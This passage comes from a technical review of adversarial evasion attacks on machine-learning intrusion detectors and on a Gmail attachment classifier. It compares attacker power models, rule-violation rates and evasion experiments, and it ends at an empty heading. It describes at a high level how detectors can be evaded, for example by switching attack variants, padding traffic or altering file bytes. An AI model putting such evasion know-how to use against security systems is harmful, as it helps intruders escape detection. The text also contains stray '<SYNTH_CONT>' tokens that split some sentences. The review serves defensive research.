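Part of the robustness that Sheatsley and colleagues attributed to domain constraints may come from weak attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing experiment with rules learned by elimination. Their attack, CaFA, produced valid, misclassified samples 87.6% of the time, compared with the 60% Sheatsley and colleagues had reported for theirs. These figures are not directly comparable because the two groups used different neural networks and grouped numerical values differently. With the same network and rules, however, a tuned version of PGD reached only 67.1%. Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to CaFA handling mixed feature types better and changing fewer features when it moves a sample.

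The quality of the rules matters at least as much. On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time against a rule set roughly as weak as the smallest one in the quality table, but about 30% of the time against a set about as good as the chosen one. The drop is probably due partly to better rules catching impossible records and partly to stricter rules rejecting possible ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether learned rules lead to samples that someone can build. They took 11 real phishing websites that their own classifier detected, generated altered feature vectors for them, and tried to change each website by hand to match its vector. They could make about 55% of the websites evade the classifier without changing their appearance. The learned rules did not improve this result, since a version of CaFA that ignored them and changed as few features as possible did at least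 as well. The rules captured obvious relationships, such as a web address not containing more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link, so a feature vector that satisfied them could still describe a web page that nobody could build.

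## What an attacker can reach, know and do

A flow record can satisfy every consistency rule and still be one that an attacker cannot produce. The rules describe what traffic can look like regardless of who sends it, so they do not account for which machines the attacker controls, how much the attacker knows about the detector, or whether the attacker can find out if a change worked.

### Who controls the data

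*What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) follows an attack's data from the attacker's computer to the detector. The table shows who controls each stage.

| Stage | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's computer | A program starts the attack | The attacker, within the rights of the user account |
| Outgoing packets | The operating system splits the data into packets | The attacker, mostly indirectly |
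| Network | Some packets arrive late or get lost | Nobody completely |
| Replies | The target answers | Whoever runs the target |
| Capture | A router copies the packets | The defender |
| Flow records | An exporter summarises the packets | The defender |
| Feature vector | Software selects and rescales the features | The defender |

An attacker cannot modify a packet once it has left the computer, but the network may still change what the router records. Suppose the sender of the four-packet flow transmits packets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 bytes, and the network loses the last one. The sender's computer transmits it again, wherever the loss happened. If the loss happened after the router had copied the packet, the router records five packets, 1,400 bytes and a mean of 280. If it happened earlier, the router records four packets, 1,000 bytes and a mean of 250.

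Most experiments make changes late in this chain, by editing feature vectors or recorded packets. To do the same on a real network, an attacker would need control of the router, the exporter or the detector, and with that much control would have little need for subtle evasion.

### Five kinds of power

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* turns these considerations into a checklist of five elements of the target system and rates the attacker's "power", meaning knowledge and control, over each. One element is the oracle, which is any way for the attacker to learn how the detector classified an input. Another is manipulation depth, which is whether the attacker changes real traffic or feature values.

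The paper's attacker already controls an ordinary computer inside the monitored network. The table adds two attackers, an outsider on the internet and an employee who runs a detector built in-house, and their ratings follow from the same reasoning.

| Element | Possible power | Outsider | Intruder on an ordinary computer | Employee who runs the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | none, read or write | none | usually none | read, perhaps write |
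| Feature set | none, partial or full | partial, by guessing | partial, by guessing | full |
| Detection model | none, partial or full | none | usually none | full |
| Oracle | none, limited or unlimited | usually none | none or limited | unlimited |
| Manipulation depth | real traffic or feature values | own traffic | own traffic | possibly both |

An intruder who breaks into the network gains little power over the detector, because organisations keep the training data and the model on protected machines that ordinary computers cannot contact. If the detector retrains on recent traffic, some of the intruder's traffic may enter the training data, but the intruder cannot confirm this. The features are easier to guess because many detectors use similar ones, such as durations and byte totals.

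Attackers have difficulty getting feedback because a NIDS sends its alerts to administrators. The paper describes three exceptions. The detector may be connected to a system that automatically blocks suspicious traffic, so the attacker notices which connections fail. The attacker may gain access to the detector's logs. The attacker may also buy the same commercial product and test it privately, although the target's copy could be configured differently. Every test on the real network creates suspicious traffic that another defence might catch, so a careful attacker would spread a few tests over days or weeks.

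If an organization buys a detector instead of building one, the training data and the model stay with the vendor, where they are harder to steal, but an attacker can buy the product too.

The most realistic attacker in this scheme alters real traffic, guesses some of the features, gets no feedback and never sees the training data. Few of the studies published up to March 2021 assumed such an attacker. The ratings are expert judgments about difficulty, though, not measurements of how often intruders obtain each kind of power.

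### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy reach a similar conclusion with an attack tree, a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into the things needed to achieve it. At some branches any one of the listed requirements is enough, and at others the attacker needs all of them. Their tree, in a draft dated March 2026, draws on papers published since 2022.

The tree has two main branches. An attacker who changes the feature vector needs access to it, and must know which features can be changed and have up-to-date knowledge of the model. Outsiders have no access to the vector, so elShehaby and Matrawy consider this branch highly impractical. An attacker who changes packets can reach them, but must make sure they still travel correctly and do their malicious work, and must deal with side effects on other features. According to the tree, this attacker also needs to know the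 features and the model.

That last requirement is debatable, because an attacker needs such knowledge to aim for a particular feature vector, but not to try a change and hope that it helps. The tree allows for such blind changes, which are one of three routes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider partly practical. Each route comes from a published attack.

| Route | What the attacker relies on | Main weaknesses |
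|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Random padding, with no knowledge of the model and no feedback | May do nothing, or make the attack easier to detect |
| Side channels | Indirect signs of the detector's behaviour, such as response times and processor use | The signs vary with network load and hardware, and watching them takes a long time |
| Substitute model | A model trained on similar traffic, whose mistakes the target may share | The published attack assumes access to half of the target's training data |

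The side-channel route may be even harder than the table shows, because the processor belongs to the defender and an outsider would struggle to measure how busy it is.

The draft's title calls evasion "impractical", but its text says that these three routes could still do serious damage. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the known methods are unreliable or take a lot of resources. How much these limits matter depends on the attacker. A criminal who controls thousands of hijacked computers can accept that a blind change fails on most of them, but an intruder who would lose everything after one alert can't accept that risk.

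### What a day of retraining did

Many detectors learn from new traffic regularly, so an attacker's knowledge of the model goes out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested how much this helps the defender. They trained a neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is divided by day, and retrained each one daily on a random sample of all the data so far. The retraining data contained no adversarial samples.

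The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and could edit feature vectors directly. The attacker calculated gradients that day and used them to attack that day's model and the models retrained one and two days later. The table shows the share of malicious flows detected.

| Detector | Attack | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
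| Neural network | Fast gradient sign method | 100% | 51.3% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Neural network | PGD | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Fast gradient sign method | 100% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Either | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

(The 89.6% in the first row is probably a misprint, because the accuracy and F1 score reported with it imply about 94%. A third gradient-based attack gave results close to those of PGD.)

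The draft emphasises accuracy, which makes the attacks on the convolutional network look more successful as evasion than they were. PGD cut the network's accuracy from 99.7% to 58.4%, but the network still detected 92% of the malicious flows. The experimenters had also altered the benign flows, and the network misclassified many of them as attacks. These false alarms are a problem for a defender, but they do not count as evasion because no malicious flow goes undetected as a result.

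Day-old gradients worked much less well against the other two detectors. It is unclear whether retraining made the models more robust or only made the attacker's information stale, because the results do not include an attack on the retrained models with fresh gradients. Surprisingly, one day of extra data took the support vector machine from missing every malicious flow to missing none.

elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that retraining would probably not stop blind changes, which use no gradients. It can also make a model vulnerable to inputs that the previous version classified correctly. An attacker might also look for changes that work on many versions of a model at once. In an experiment with a file-type classifier, described below, such changes often fooled a privately retrained copy that the attacker could not inspect.

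### Changing the attack itself

Verkerken and colleagues argue that a real intruder would do something simpler than any of this and carry out the attack in a slightly different way, which they call a host-space perturbation. Suppose an attacker controls a set of computers H and would normally reach a goal G through operations O. A host-space perturbation is any other set of operations O′ that reaches G from H without giving the attacker extra computers or privileges along the way. The attacker must hope that O′ will evade detection, but it still counts as a host-space perturbation if it doesn't.

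Here the attacker generates traffic from scratch, whereas the problem-space attacks described earlier transform an existing malicious object. The new traffic's features may be very far from those of the original.

Researchers disagree about whether this still counts as an adversarial attack. According to the 2021 paper with the power model, writing a completely new malware variant would defeat the purpose, because adversarial changes are supposed to be small. Verkerken and colleagues reply that the attacker's own change is small, even if the features change a great deal as a result. The disagreement is partly about terminology, which doesn't matter to an intruder. Giovanni Apruzzese is an author of both papers.

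#### A gap in the literature

Verkerken and colleagues collected 316 papers to find out whether anyone had tested such changes, starting from six well-known papers and following citations. They narrowed these to 201 with a keyword search and analysed them by hand. None of the 201 tested a detector by having the attacker's computer carry out the attack differently, and only 12 collected new data from a real network.

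One paper came close by changing the attacking computer's network configuration to delay traffic, but this requires administrator rights, and the paper did not specify whether its attacker had them. Verkerken and colleagues acknowledge that the review may have missed relevant work because it depended on the six starting papers.

The review also shows disagreement about the random padding that elShehaby and Matrawy rank among the most practical attacks. In the original experiment, the researchers added the padding to recorded packets. Verkerken and colleagues point out that larger packets use more bandwidth and might arrive in a different order on a live network, so the padded recording may not match what a router would have captured.

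#### The tests

The main tests used two variants, A and B, of an attack that guesses passwords for a remote-login server. The variants distribute their login attempts across connections differently. The corrected versions of the CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 datasets contain only variant A, so the researchers generated traffic for variant B in a simulated network that resembled the datasets' original networks. They also ran both variants on a real home network with more than 35 active devices.

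Every detector found at least 99% of the variant it had trained on, with almost no false alarms. The table shows how much of the other variant each one found.

| Detector | 2017 data, trained on A only | 2017 data, trained on all attacks | 2018 data, trained on A | Home network, trained on A | Home network, trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
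| Boosted trees | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In 17 of the 25 cases, the detector missed practically everything. But the table also shows that three detectors were barely affected, which contradicts the abstract's claim that detectors that recognise one variant cannot detect any attempt with the other. One of the three, the boosted trees, lost almost all of its ability to detect variant B when trained on a wider range of attacks.

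The simulated network could have caused some of the failures on the benchmark data. In further tests, the researchers kept variant A and changed only the network conditions or the operating system. Most detectors still caught 73% or more of the attack, so the simulation alone is unlikely to explain a drop to zero. But the random forest trained on the 2018 data fell to zero in these tests too, which makes its result in the table hard to interpret.

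Those changes also required more privileges than switching variants, and mostly achieved less. Switching to a different password-guessing program had mixed results. With one program, the support vector machine and the neural network still detected at least 89% of the traffic on both datasets, while the tree-based detectors detected about 2% or less.

Detection of other types of attack was equally uneven. Detectors trained on the 2017 data missed every flow from new versions of a denial-of-service attack but caught 57% to 71% of new port scans. On a separate dataset of smart-device traffic, a decision tree fully detected a password-guessing attack that four other detectors missed completely.

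These tests are severe because most of the detectors were trained on only one way of carrying out each attack. A company could train its detector on several. When Verkerken and colleagues added examples of a new variant to the training data, detection of that variant rose above 99.9%. This protects against variants the defender has thought of. The tests did not cover other defences, such as a login server that records failed passwords.

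The attacker also has to guess whether a switch will work. On the home network, switching from A to B defeated the neural network completely, but switching from B to A achieved nothing. An intruder who does not know what the detector was trained on cannot tell which case applies, so this attack has the same weakness as the blind changes in the attack tree.

#### Consistent numbers, wrong traffic

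Verkerken and colleagues also tried to imitate the change of variant by editing flow records. They took records of one variant, multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by the factor they expected, and recalculated the dependent features to satisfy the domain constraints. They then gave these records to detectors trained on real traffic from the imitated variant.

If the imitation had been accurate, all five detectors should have recognised it. The neural network and the support vector machine did, but the three tree-based detectors caught none of it. The real variants differed from the imitation in ways the researchers had not predicted, including the timing between packets. Keeping the edited records consistent was therefore not enough to reproduce the traffic of an attack the researchers knew well, and an experimenter could have mistaken the missed detections for successful evasion.

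### What real attackers appear to do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, such as the cropping and blurring of phishing pages mentioned in the first section. The team included researchers from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cites Apruzzese's work for the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection.

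*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what third parties can access in their systems. Only 4.1% described conditions that would allow a white-box evasion attack, which requires access to both the model and its inputs. If access to the model is not required, the figure rises to 34.6%.

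Black-box attacks often need many queries, but many respondents allowed few or none. About 37% said that outsiders could submit no queries at all, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published black-box attacks in the comparison needed, although systems with no limit also permit that many.

The survey covers AI in general, and only about one in seven respondents worked for a cybersecurity company. Because its questions covered official access, the figures exclude anyone who steals a model, guesses its features, or sends traffic past a detector without permission.

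Companies seem to act as if the risk were low. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite an earlier study in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. They consider this reasonable for most firms, because robust models tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are adversarial, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same, and training costs are ignored, the robust model is worth having only when

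z < A × p

With 95% accuracy and 1% adversarial inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the costs are equal. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same cost model would justify a loss of up to about 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues note that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. Their general advice is therefore less convincing for an intrusion detector, where one missed attack may cost far more than one false alarm.

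### A gradient attack on a production system

Gradient-based attacks can work outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested the system that scans Gmail attachments, with Google's permission. Most of the team worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a neural network to help identify each file's type and send it to a suitable scanner. An attacker who fools this network may get a malicious document sent to a scanner not meant for documents, without needing to fool the specialised document scanner.

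White-box access was realistic here because Google had published the network and Gmail was using the same parameters. Under the power model, such access is unlikely because defenders are assumed to keep their models on protected machines, which isn't true when the defender releases the model. An attachment also reaches the classifier exactly as the sender wrote it, because no network or flow exporter alters it on the way.

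The researchers first ignored whether the altered files would still open. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to fool the network about 90% of the time. They then restricted the changes to parts of a file that can vary without affecting how it works. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to succeed 90% of the time, and the attack eventually succeeded on every file.

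These rates measure how often the file type is misidentified, not how often malware is delivered. For the complete system, Nasr and colleagues report a proof of concept in which a malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus products already failed to detect, and had to make further changes to get past Gmail's other checks. Those changes could make a recipient less likely to open the file. They confirmed that the malware still worked in the files used for this demonstration, but did not confirm this for every format.

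They also tested whether Google could solve the problem by retraining the network and keeping the new version private. With ten bytes changed, an attack designed on one retrained copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target itself. But the success rate rose again when the attacker trained many copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them. This is a reason not to rely on the retraining result for intrusion detectors, where the simulated attacker used only one outdated model. The evidence is indirect, because the two experiments involve different data and kinds of retraining.

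The defence that Google eventually adopted scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to the network. Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who obtained the key and the private model could still succeed.

### What missing evidence can show

Nasr and colleagues agree that real gradient-based attacks are very rare, and give the usual explanation that attackers nearly always have an easier way. The Gmail test shows that whether they do depends on the target. Once a vulnerable model is public and its mistakes are useful to an attacker, calculating gradients may be less work than disguising malware by hand.

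The lack of known cases is informative only if investigators would recognise one. A successful evasion raises no alert, and even if someone later finds the altered file, they may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the changes. A few odd bytes could come from a gradient, a random search or a lucky guess. Companies also have reasons not to publish successful attacks on their own products.

Suppose attackers had used gradients in 20 intrusions, and investigators had an independent 5% chance of recognising this each time. The chance that they missed all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the chance of recognition were 50%, it would be about one in a million. Nobody has measured the real chance of recognition, so the absence of known cases can't rule out occasional use by skilled attackers. It is better evidence that gradients are not a standard criminal technique, because investigators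 would be much less likely to miss thousands of such attacks.

Attackers may avoid gradients because simpler methods already work, so their avoidance is not evidence that detectors are hard to evade. In the password-guessing tests, attacks that calculated no gradients defeated most of the detectors.

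## How many published adversarial samples break the rules

Several research groups have run well-known feature-space attacks and counted how many of the altered records break consistency rules. An early paper, *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020), found "a large proportion of invalid examples", and some later groups have reported rates above 80%. These groups generated their own samples with published attack algorithms and did not check the samples used in other groups' papers, so their percentages apply to particular algorithms, datasets and settings, not to the literature as a whole.

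### Attacks that change many features

In their 2021 experiments on the reduced NSL-KDD and phishing data, Sheatsley and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifiers. The attacker aimed to lower overall accuracy, so it altered test records of every class. Up to 82% of the PGD samples broke at least one learned rule. This percentage counts every altered record, including those the classifier still labelled correctly.

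At each step, PGD could move every numerical feature by 1% of its range and switch categories. On both datasets, at least 60% of its samples broke a rule after more than ten steps. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, no more than 10% of its samples were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD.

They learned these loosest rules from the complete datasets, including the test records, so every unaltered record passed and all the violations came from the alterations. Some of the rejected samples may still be possible, because even the loosest rules reject a few genuine records that are missing from the data, and an altered record may differ more from the recorded data than a new genuine one does. Loose rules also miss some impossible records, which pushes the count too low.

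Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, also used NSL-KDD but altered only its malicious records. They ran seven attacks on a neural network, and up to 80.3% of the samples from a single attack were invalid. Again, attacks that make small or selective changes did better. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, produced the fewest invalid samples. Grini and colleagues considered JSMA the most practical of the seven because it changes few features. They considered PGD and the fast gradient sign method less suitable because both tend to change every feature.

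Their rules differ from the learned ones. A sample passes only if its yes-or-no features are 0 or 1 after rounding, it has exactly one protocol, and its service and connection status fit that protocol. No rule relates two numerical features, such as duration and byte count, so a sample that passes may still be impossible.

Two details of the published filter could make the count too high. The filter has a branch only for TCP records, so as printed it would reject every UDP record, even an unaltered one. The code Grini and colleagues ran may have been more complete, since they list valid UDP services elsewhere. They also describe rounding to the nearest whole number, but the printed version converts values to integers, which in many programming languages drops the fraction. If an attack lowered the TCP feature from 1 to 0.97, the conversion would turn it into 0 and leave the record with no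 protocol. Running the filter on unaltered records would have shown whether either problem occurred, but they report no such test.

Detectors can catch nearly all of an attack's altered flows even when most of those flows are impossible because they break the rules. In Zaro's test of eight equalities, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows, averaged over the equalities, broke an equality that involved a changed feature. With the smallest changes, which multiplied or divided a typical feature by about 1.18, the range was 74% to 81%, yet all four detectors still caught at least 99.7% of these flows, whichever attack had produced them.

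### Measured vulnerability after enforcing the rules

Sheatsley and colleagues tried to move invalid samples to nearby points that satisfied the rules. This helped the defender most on the phishing data, where it restored 34% of the classifier's accuracy under PGD.

Much of that gain may come from how the group counted invalid samples. About 40% of PGD's phishing samples remained invalid after the attempted repair, and the group counted these as correctly classified, which alone could produce a gain of this size. The counting does not explain everything, because the repair usually worked when PGD had taken only a few steps, and the classifier then labelled many of the repaired samples correctly. On NSL-KDD, longer PGD runs produced more samples beyond repair, so the counting raised the measured accuracy and made the longer attacks look weaker.

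Grini and colleagues discarded invalid samples instead. They report that this reduced "severity" by between 52.49% and 99.84% for most attacks. Severity appears to be the share of malicious samples that a model misclassifies. They also took samples designed to fool their first network and tested them on seven other models, before and after filtering. The table shows some of the results.

| Model tested | Attack | Severity before filtering | Severity after filtering |
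|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | PGD | 53.80% | 1.70% |
| Convolutional network | PGD | 54.38% | 0.16% |
| Random forest | DeepFool | 48.45% | 4.27% |
| Random forest | Carlini and Wagner | 39.20% | 31.39% |
| Nearest neighbours | JSMA | 35.39% | 44.13% |

(Grini and colleagues describe the first drop as 52.10%, so they are counting in percentage points.)

Severity fell after filtering in 41 of the 42 combinations of model and attack, and rose in the one in the last row. Filtering could not have raised it if the discarded samples had stayed in the total as failed attacks. At least for that combination, then, the second figure must be the share of the remaining samples that the model got wrong.

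If they calculated every figure this way, the low values mean that the models correctly classified nearly all the samples that passed the filter, but the values do not show how many passed. DeepFool, PGD and a close relative of PGD end at the same severity on the support vector machine, 1.70%, and they also match one another on the decision tree, the random forest and the nearest-neighbour model. Three different attacks would not normally give identical results. Perhaps the filter left the same few barely altered records each time, but it is impossible to tell without the number of remaining samples.

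### Violations among successful evasions

The counts so far include samples that failed to fool the classifier. Espindola and colleagues also counted violations among successful evasions alone. Their neural network used 49 features from UNSW-NB15 flows, 24 describing timing and 25 describing volume, such as packet sizes and byte totals. It detected 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service records.

They altered the detected records with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM in the table) and with PGD, both with full knowledge of the network. The attacks could change only timing features, only volume features, or both. The researchers tried 14 limits on the size of the changes, the largest of which was a tenth of each feature's range. They recorded a violation when an altered record failed one of their eight checks, all of which the original had passed. These are the results at the largest limit:

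| Features changed | Attack | Attack success rate | Violations among all 4,788 records | Violations among successful evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.45% | 2.9% | 2.0% (58 of 2,942) |
| Timing | PGD | 59.98% | 35.7% | 56.3% (1,618 of 2,872) |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.41% | 95.4% | 98.7% (3,422 of 3,467) |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35% | 95.9% | 99.97% (3,894 of 3,895) |
| Both | FGSM | 60.78% | 95.4% | 98.5% (2,867 of 2,910) |
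| Both | PGD | 80.85% | 95.6% | 99.8% (3,865 of 3,871) |

The success rate does not indicate how many records are contradictory. The fast gradient sign method succeeded about 61% of the time both when it changed only timing features and when it changed all features, but 2.9% of all records broke the rules in the first case and 95.4% in the second.

#### Why the volume figures are so high

The exporter lists the same byte total under two different names for the whole flow, and does the same for the sent packets and for the replies. Three of the eight checks compare these copies. A gradient-based attack treats the copies as separate features. In the four-packet flow used throughout, both copies would hold 1,000 bytes. If an attack raised one to 1,001, the record would fail, because the checks tolerate a difference of only about 0.011 bytes at that size. An attack could just as easily violate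 another check, which requires the variance to equal the square of the standard deviation.

The 98.5% figure means that nearly all the evading records were impossible as written, but Espindola and colleagues do not report how often each check failed or by how much. Some records may describe traffic that no sender could come close to producing. Others may contain only a small mismatch that an experimenter could fix by copying one value over the other.

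#### Why the timing figures differ

Only the rule for flows without replies involves timing, so every violation in the timing-only attacks was a nonzero value in a reply feature of such a flow. Changes in timing could not be detected in any other flow, so the 2.0% violation rate for the fast gradient sign method does not show that the other 98% of its evasions were possible.

The difference between the two attacks is harder to explain, and Espindola and colleagues do not try to explain it. One possibility is that PGD starts raising reply timings partway through its steps, while the fast gradient sign method stops at the smallest change that works.

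PGD's violations were also more common among its successes, occurring in 56.3% of the records that evaded detection and 4.9% (93 of 1,916) of those that did not. Adding false replies may have helped PGD evade detection, or flows without replies may have been easier to disguise for another reason. The fast gradient sign method succeeded slightly more often with hardly any such violations, so evading this network did not require them.

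### Records extracted from altered packets

Espindola and colleagues also altered flows at the packet level, before feature extraction. They changed packet timing, packet length or both, using nominal factors of 10, 50 and 100, then reran the exporter. Every resulting record passed the checks.

This is largely expected, because the exporter calculates all the features from the same packets and so writes the same byte total in both places, whatever the packets contain. The result is still a useful test of the checks, because if altered but real packets had often failed, some of the violations in the edited records could have been false alarms. Espindola and colleagues therefore call the records from these packets a structural reference, meaning an example of how features relate to one another when they come from real packets.

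The records do not show whether changing packets evades the detector better or worse than changing feature values. Calculating an attack success rate would require matching each altered record to its original, but the records have no stable identifiers, and a change in timing can make the exporter divide the packets into flows differently. The strengths of the two kinds of change also can't be compared, because a packet factor of 100 has no equivalent among limits on feature values. The altered packets might represent a much weaker or much stronger attack. Espindola and colleagues report no test of whether the altered traffic would still have disrupted its target.

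### Similar data and changed meaning

Some experimenters judge altered traffic by whether it resembles the original data. Espindola and colleagues tested one form of resemblance, the correlation between each pair of features across all the records. Correlation runs from −1, when one feature falls as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together. In the original data, 219 pairs had a correlation of 0.5 or above, or −0.5 or below.

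When PGD changed only volume features, the average correlation moved by only about 0.06 and none of the 219 pairs changed sign, yet all but one of the successful evasions contained a contradiction. When the fast gradient sign method changed only timing features, the average correlation moved by about 0.20 and 66 pairs changed sign, but few records failed a check. A set of altered records can therefore have nearly normal correlations even though almost every record in it is impossible.

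Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2026) argue in *Similarity Is Not Enough* that an altered record can be close to its original and still be incoherent. In the four-packet flow, raising only the mean packet size from 250 to 251 bytes is a 0.4% change, but the new mean contradicts the recorded total.

In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the resulting errors may come from distorting the classes of traffic rather than from a real weakness in the detector.

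Suppose a flow record describes a flood of 10,000 packets in one second, and an experimenter edits it to describe ten packets in one second, adjusting every other feature to match. The classifier labels the edited record benign. The experimenter counts this as an evasion because the original record was malicious, but the label is arguably correct, since ten ordinary packets a second would not overwhelm a server. A count of rule violations would not include this case, because the edited record's features are consistent with each other.

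This argument is strongest for attacks that depend on volume. Someone guessing passwords can slow down and still get in, so a record of much less intense traffic may still describe a working attack. Catillo and colleagues call their 2025 results an initial warning and recommend "extreme caution" about conclusions on robustness, training and defence drawn from feature-space attacks. Results from two attacks on one kind of malicious traffic can justify caution, but they can't establish how often distortion explains published results.

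### Why the percentages cannot be averaged or ranked

The experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | Data | Samples in the total | Rules | Share that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheatsley and colleagues | NSL-KDD and phishing websites | All altered records | 5,330 and 1,995 learned rules | Up to 82% for PGD |
| Grini and colleagues | Malicious NSL-KDD records | Samples from each attack | Protocols, services, connection status and yes-or-no values | Up to 80.3% |
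| Zaro | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | All altered flows | Eight equalities, averaged | 74% to 93% |
| Espindola and colleagues, timing only | Denial-of-service records in UNSW-NB15 | Successful evasions | Eight checks | 2.0% and 56.3% |
| Espindola and colleagues, volume or both | Denial-of-service records in UNSW-NB15 | Successful evasions | Eight checks | 98.5% to 99.97% |

Even within one experiment, the violation rate depends on which samples are counted. For PGD on timing features, Espindola and colleagues' violation rate is 35.7% among all records and 56.3% among successful evasions. Averaging one study's rate among all records with another study's rate among successful evasions would give a figure that does not describe any set of samples.

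The violation rate depends just as much on the rules. Adding a rule or reducing the tolerance for rounding can raise the rate but never lower it. Under the strictest learned rules, which accept only records already in the data, nearly every altered sample would be invalid. We therefore can't conclude from the rates of 98.5% and 82% that the first group's attacks were less realistic. A fair ranking would need the same rules and the same kind of total for every attack, and would still apply only to data from a similar exporter. Estimating how many published samples are impossible would also require choosing a representative set of papers and obtaining their samples.

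Another problem is that each "up to" figure is the highest in a group of results. If nine attacks each produced 20% invalid samples and a tenth produced 80%, a paper could correctly report "up to 80%" even though the average was 26%. Sheatsley and colleagues' headline figure of 82% does not reflect their own attack, which produced at most 10% invalid samples after ten steps.

A reported maximum may not be the highest value in the paper. Grini and colleagues' 80.3% comes from attacks on their first neural network. When they attacked a convolutional network instead, four of the attacks, including PGD and the fast gradient sign method, produced no valid samples, so the invalid share was 100%. They take this as a sign that more complex models are more robust, but these attacks do not search for valid samples, so failing to produce any does not show that none exist.

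## Whether constraints make published evasion results unrealistic

When most of the adversarial samples in an experiment describe traffic that cannot exist, it is tempting to dismiss the experiment altogether. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Researchers offer attack success rates as evidence about real attackers.
2. An attacker who cannot write to the feature vector cannot use an impossible one.
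3. Many of the reported successes are impossible feature vectors.
4. The successes that remain are too few to support the original claim.

If all four are true of a paper, its success rate is no reason to think that real attackers can evade the detector. They still might, using possible samples that the experimenters never tried.

### What researchers claim for their results

Some researchers do make claims about real attackers. Sheatsley and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their experiments "emulate a realistic adversary" because the experiments disguised several kinds of attack as benign traffic. But their simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and edited its feature vectors directly.

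Other papers claim much less. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer kind of classifier that learns from many tables in advance, then classifies a new record using labelled examples supplied with it. The paper attacked two such models and XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, on two network traffic datasets. The attacker could see each model's probability outputs and trained a substitute network to imitate them. The attacker could also change every feature up to a set limit, and no rule kept the features consistent with one another.

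As a control, Nassiri and colleagues made random changes of the same maximum size. On traffic from smart devices, the attack reversed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct decisions at the largest size limit, compared with 26.1% for random changes. On the other dataset, random changes at that limit evaded one of the newer models almost as often as the attack did. The high evasion rate for that model therefore came more from its general sensitivity to disturbed inputs than from the attacker's skill.

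They describe all of this as "model-space vulnerability" and state that it does not establish that every altered record could be realized as network traffic. This understates the limitation, because the experiment does not establish that any of them could be. The random control does not help, since random changes ignore the same rules. Readers who see only the abstract could miss the limitation, because the abstract calls the attack "constrained", which here means that the changes are limited in size and stay within each feature's observed range.

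Feature-space tests are often defended as worst-case diagnostics. The simulated attacker has more freedom than any real one, so the test looks for weaknesses but does not predict how often criminals would exploit them. This argument works well when an attack fails. If a complete search covers every vector that an attacker could produce and finds none that evades detection, no real attacker can succeed, as the necessary condition of Pierazzi and colleagues implies. But most papers report successful attacks, and a real attacker may be unable to produce the vectors that succeeded. For those papers, the worst-case argument justifies the method only if the results are not taken to show what real attackers can do.

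A successful attack can help engineers find faults in a detector even if the altered records could not exist. Sheatsley and colleagues found that in nearly all of their 2020 samples, the service became IRC, a chat protocol, and a count of operations on access-control files rose. Records with these values were mostly benign in the data, so the detector had apparently learned a quirk of its training set.

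### Who could use an impossible vector

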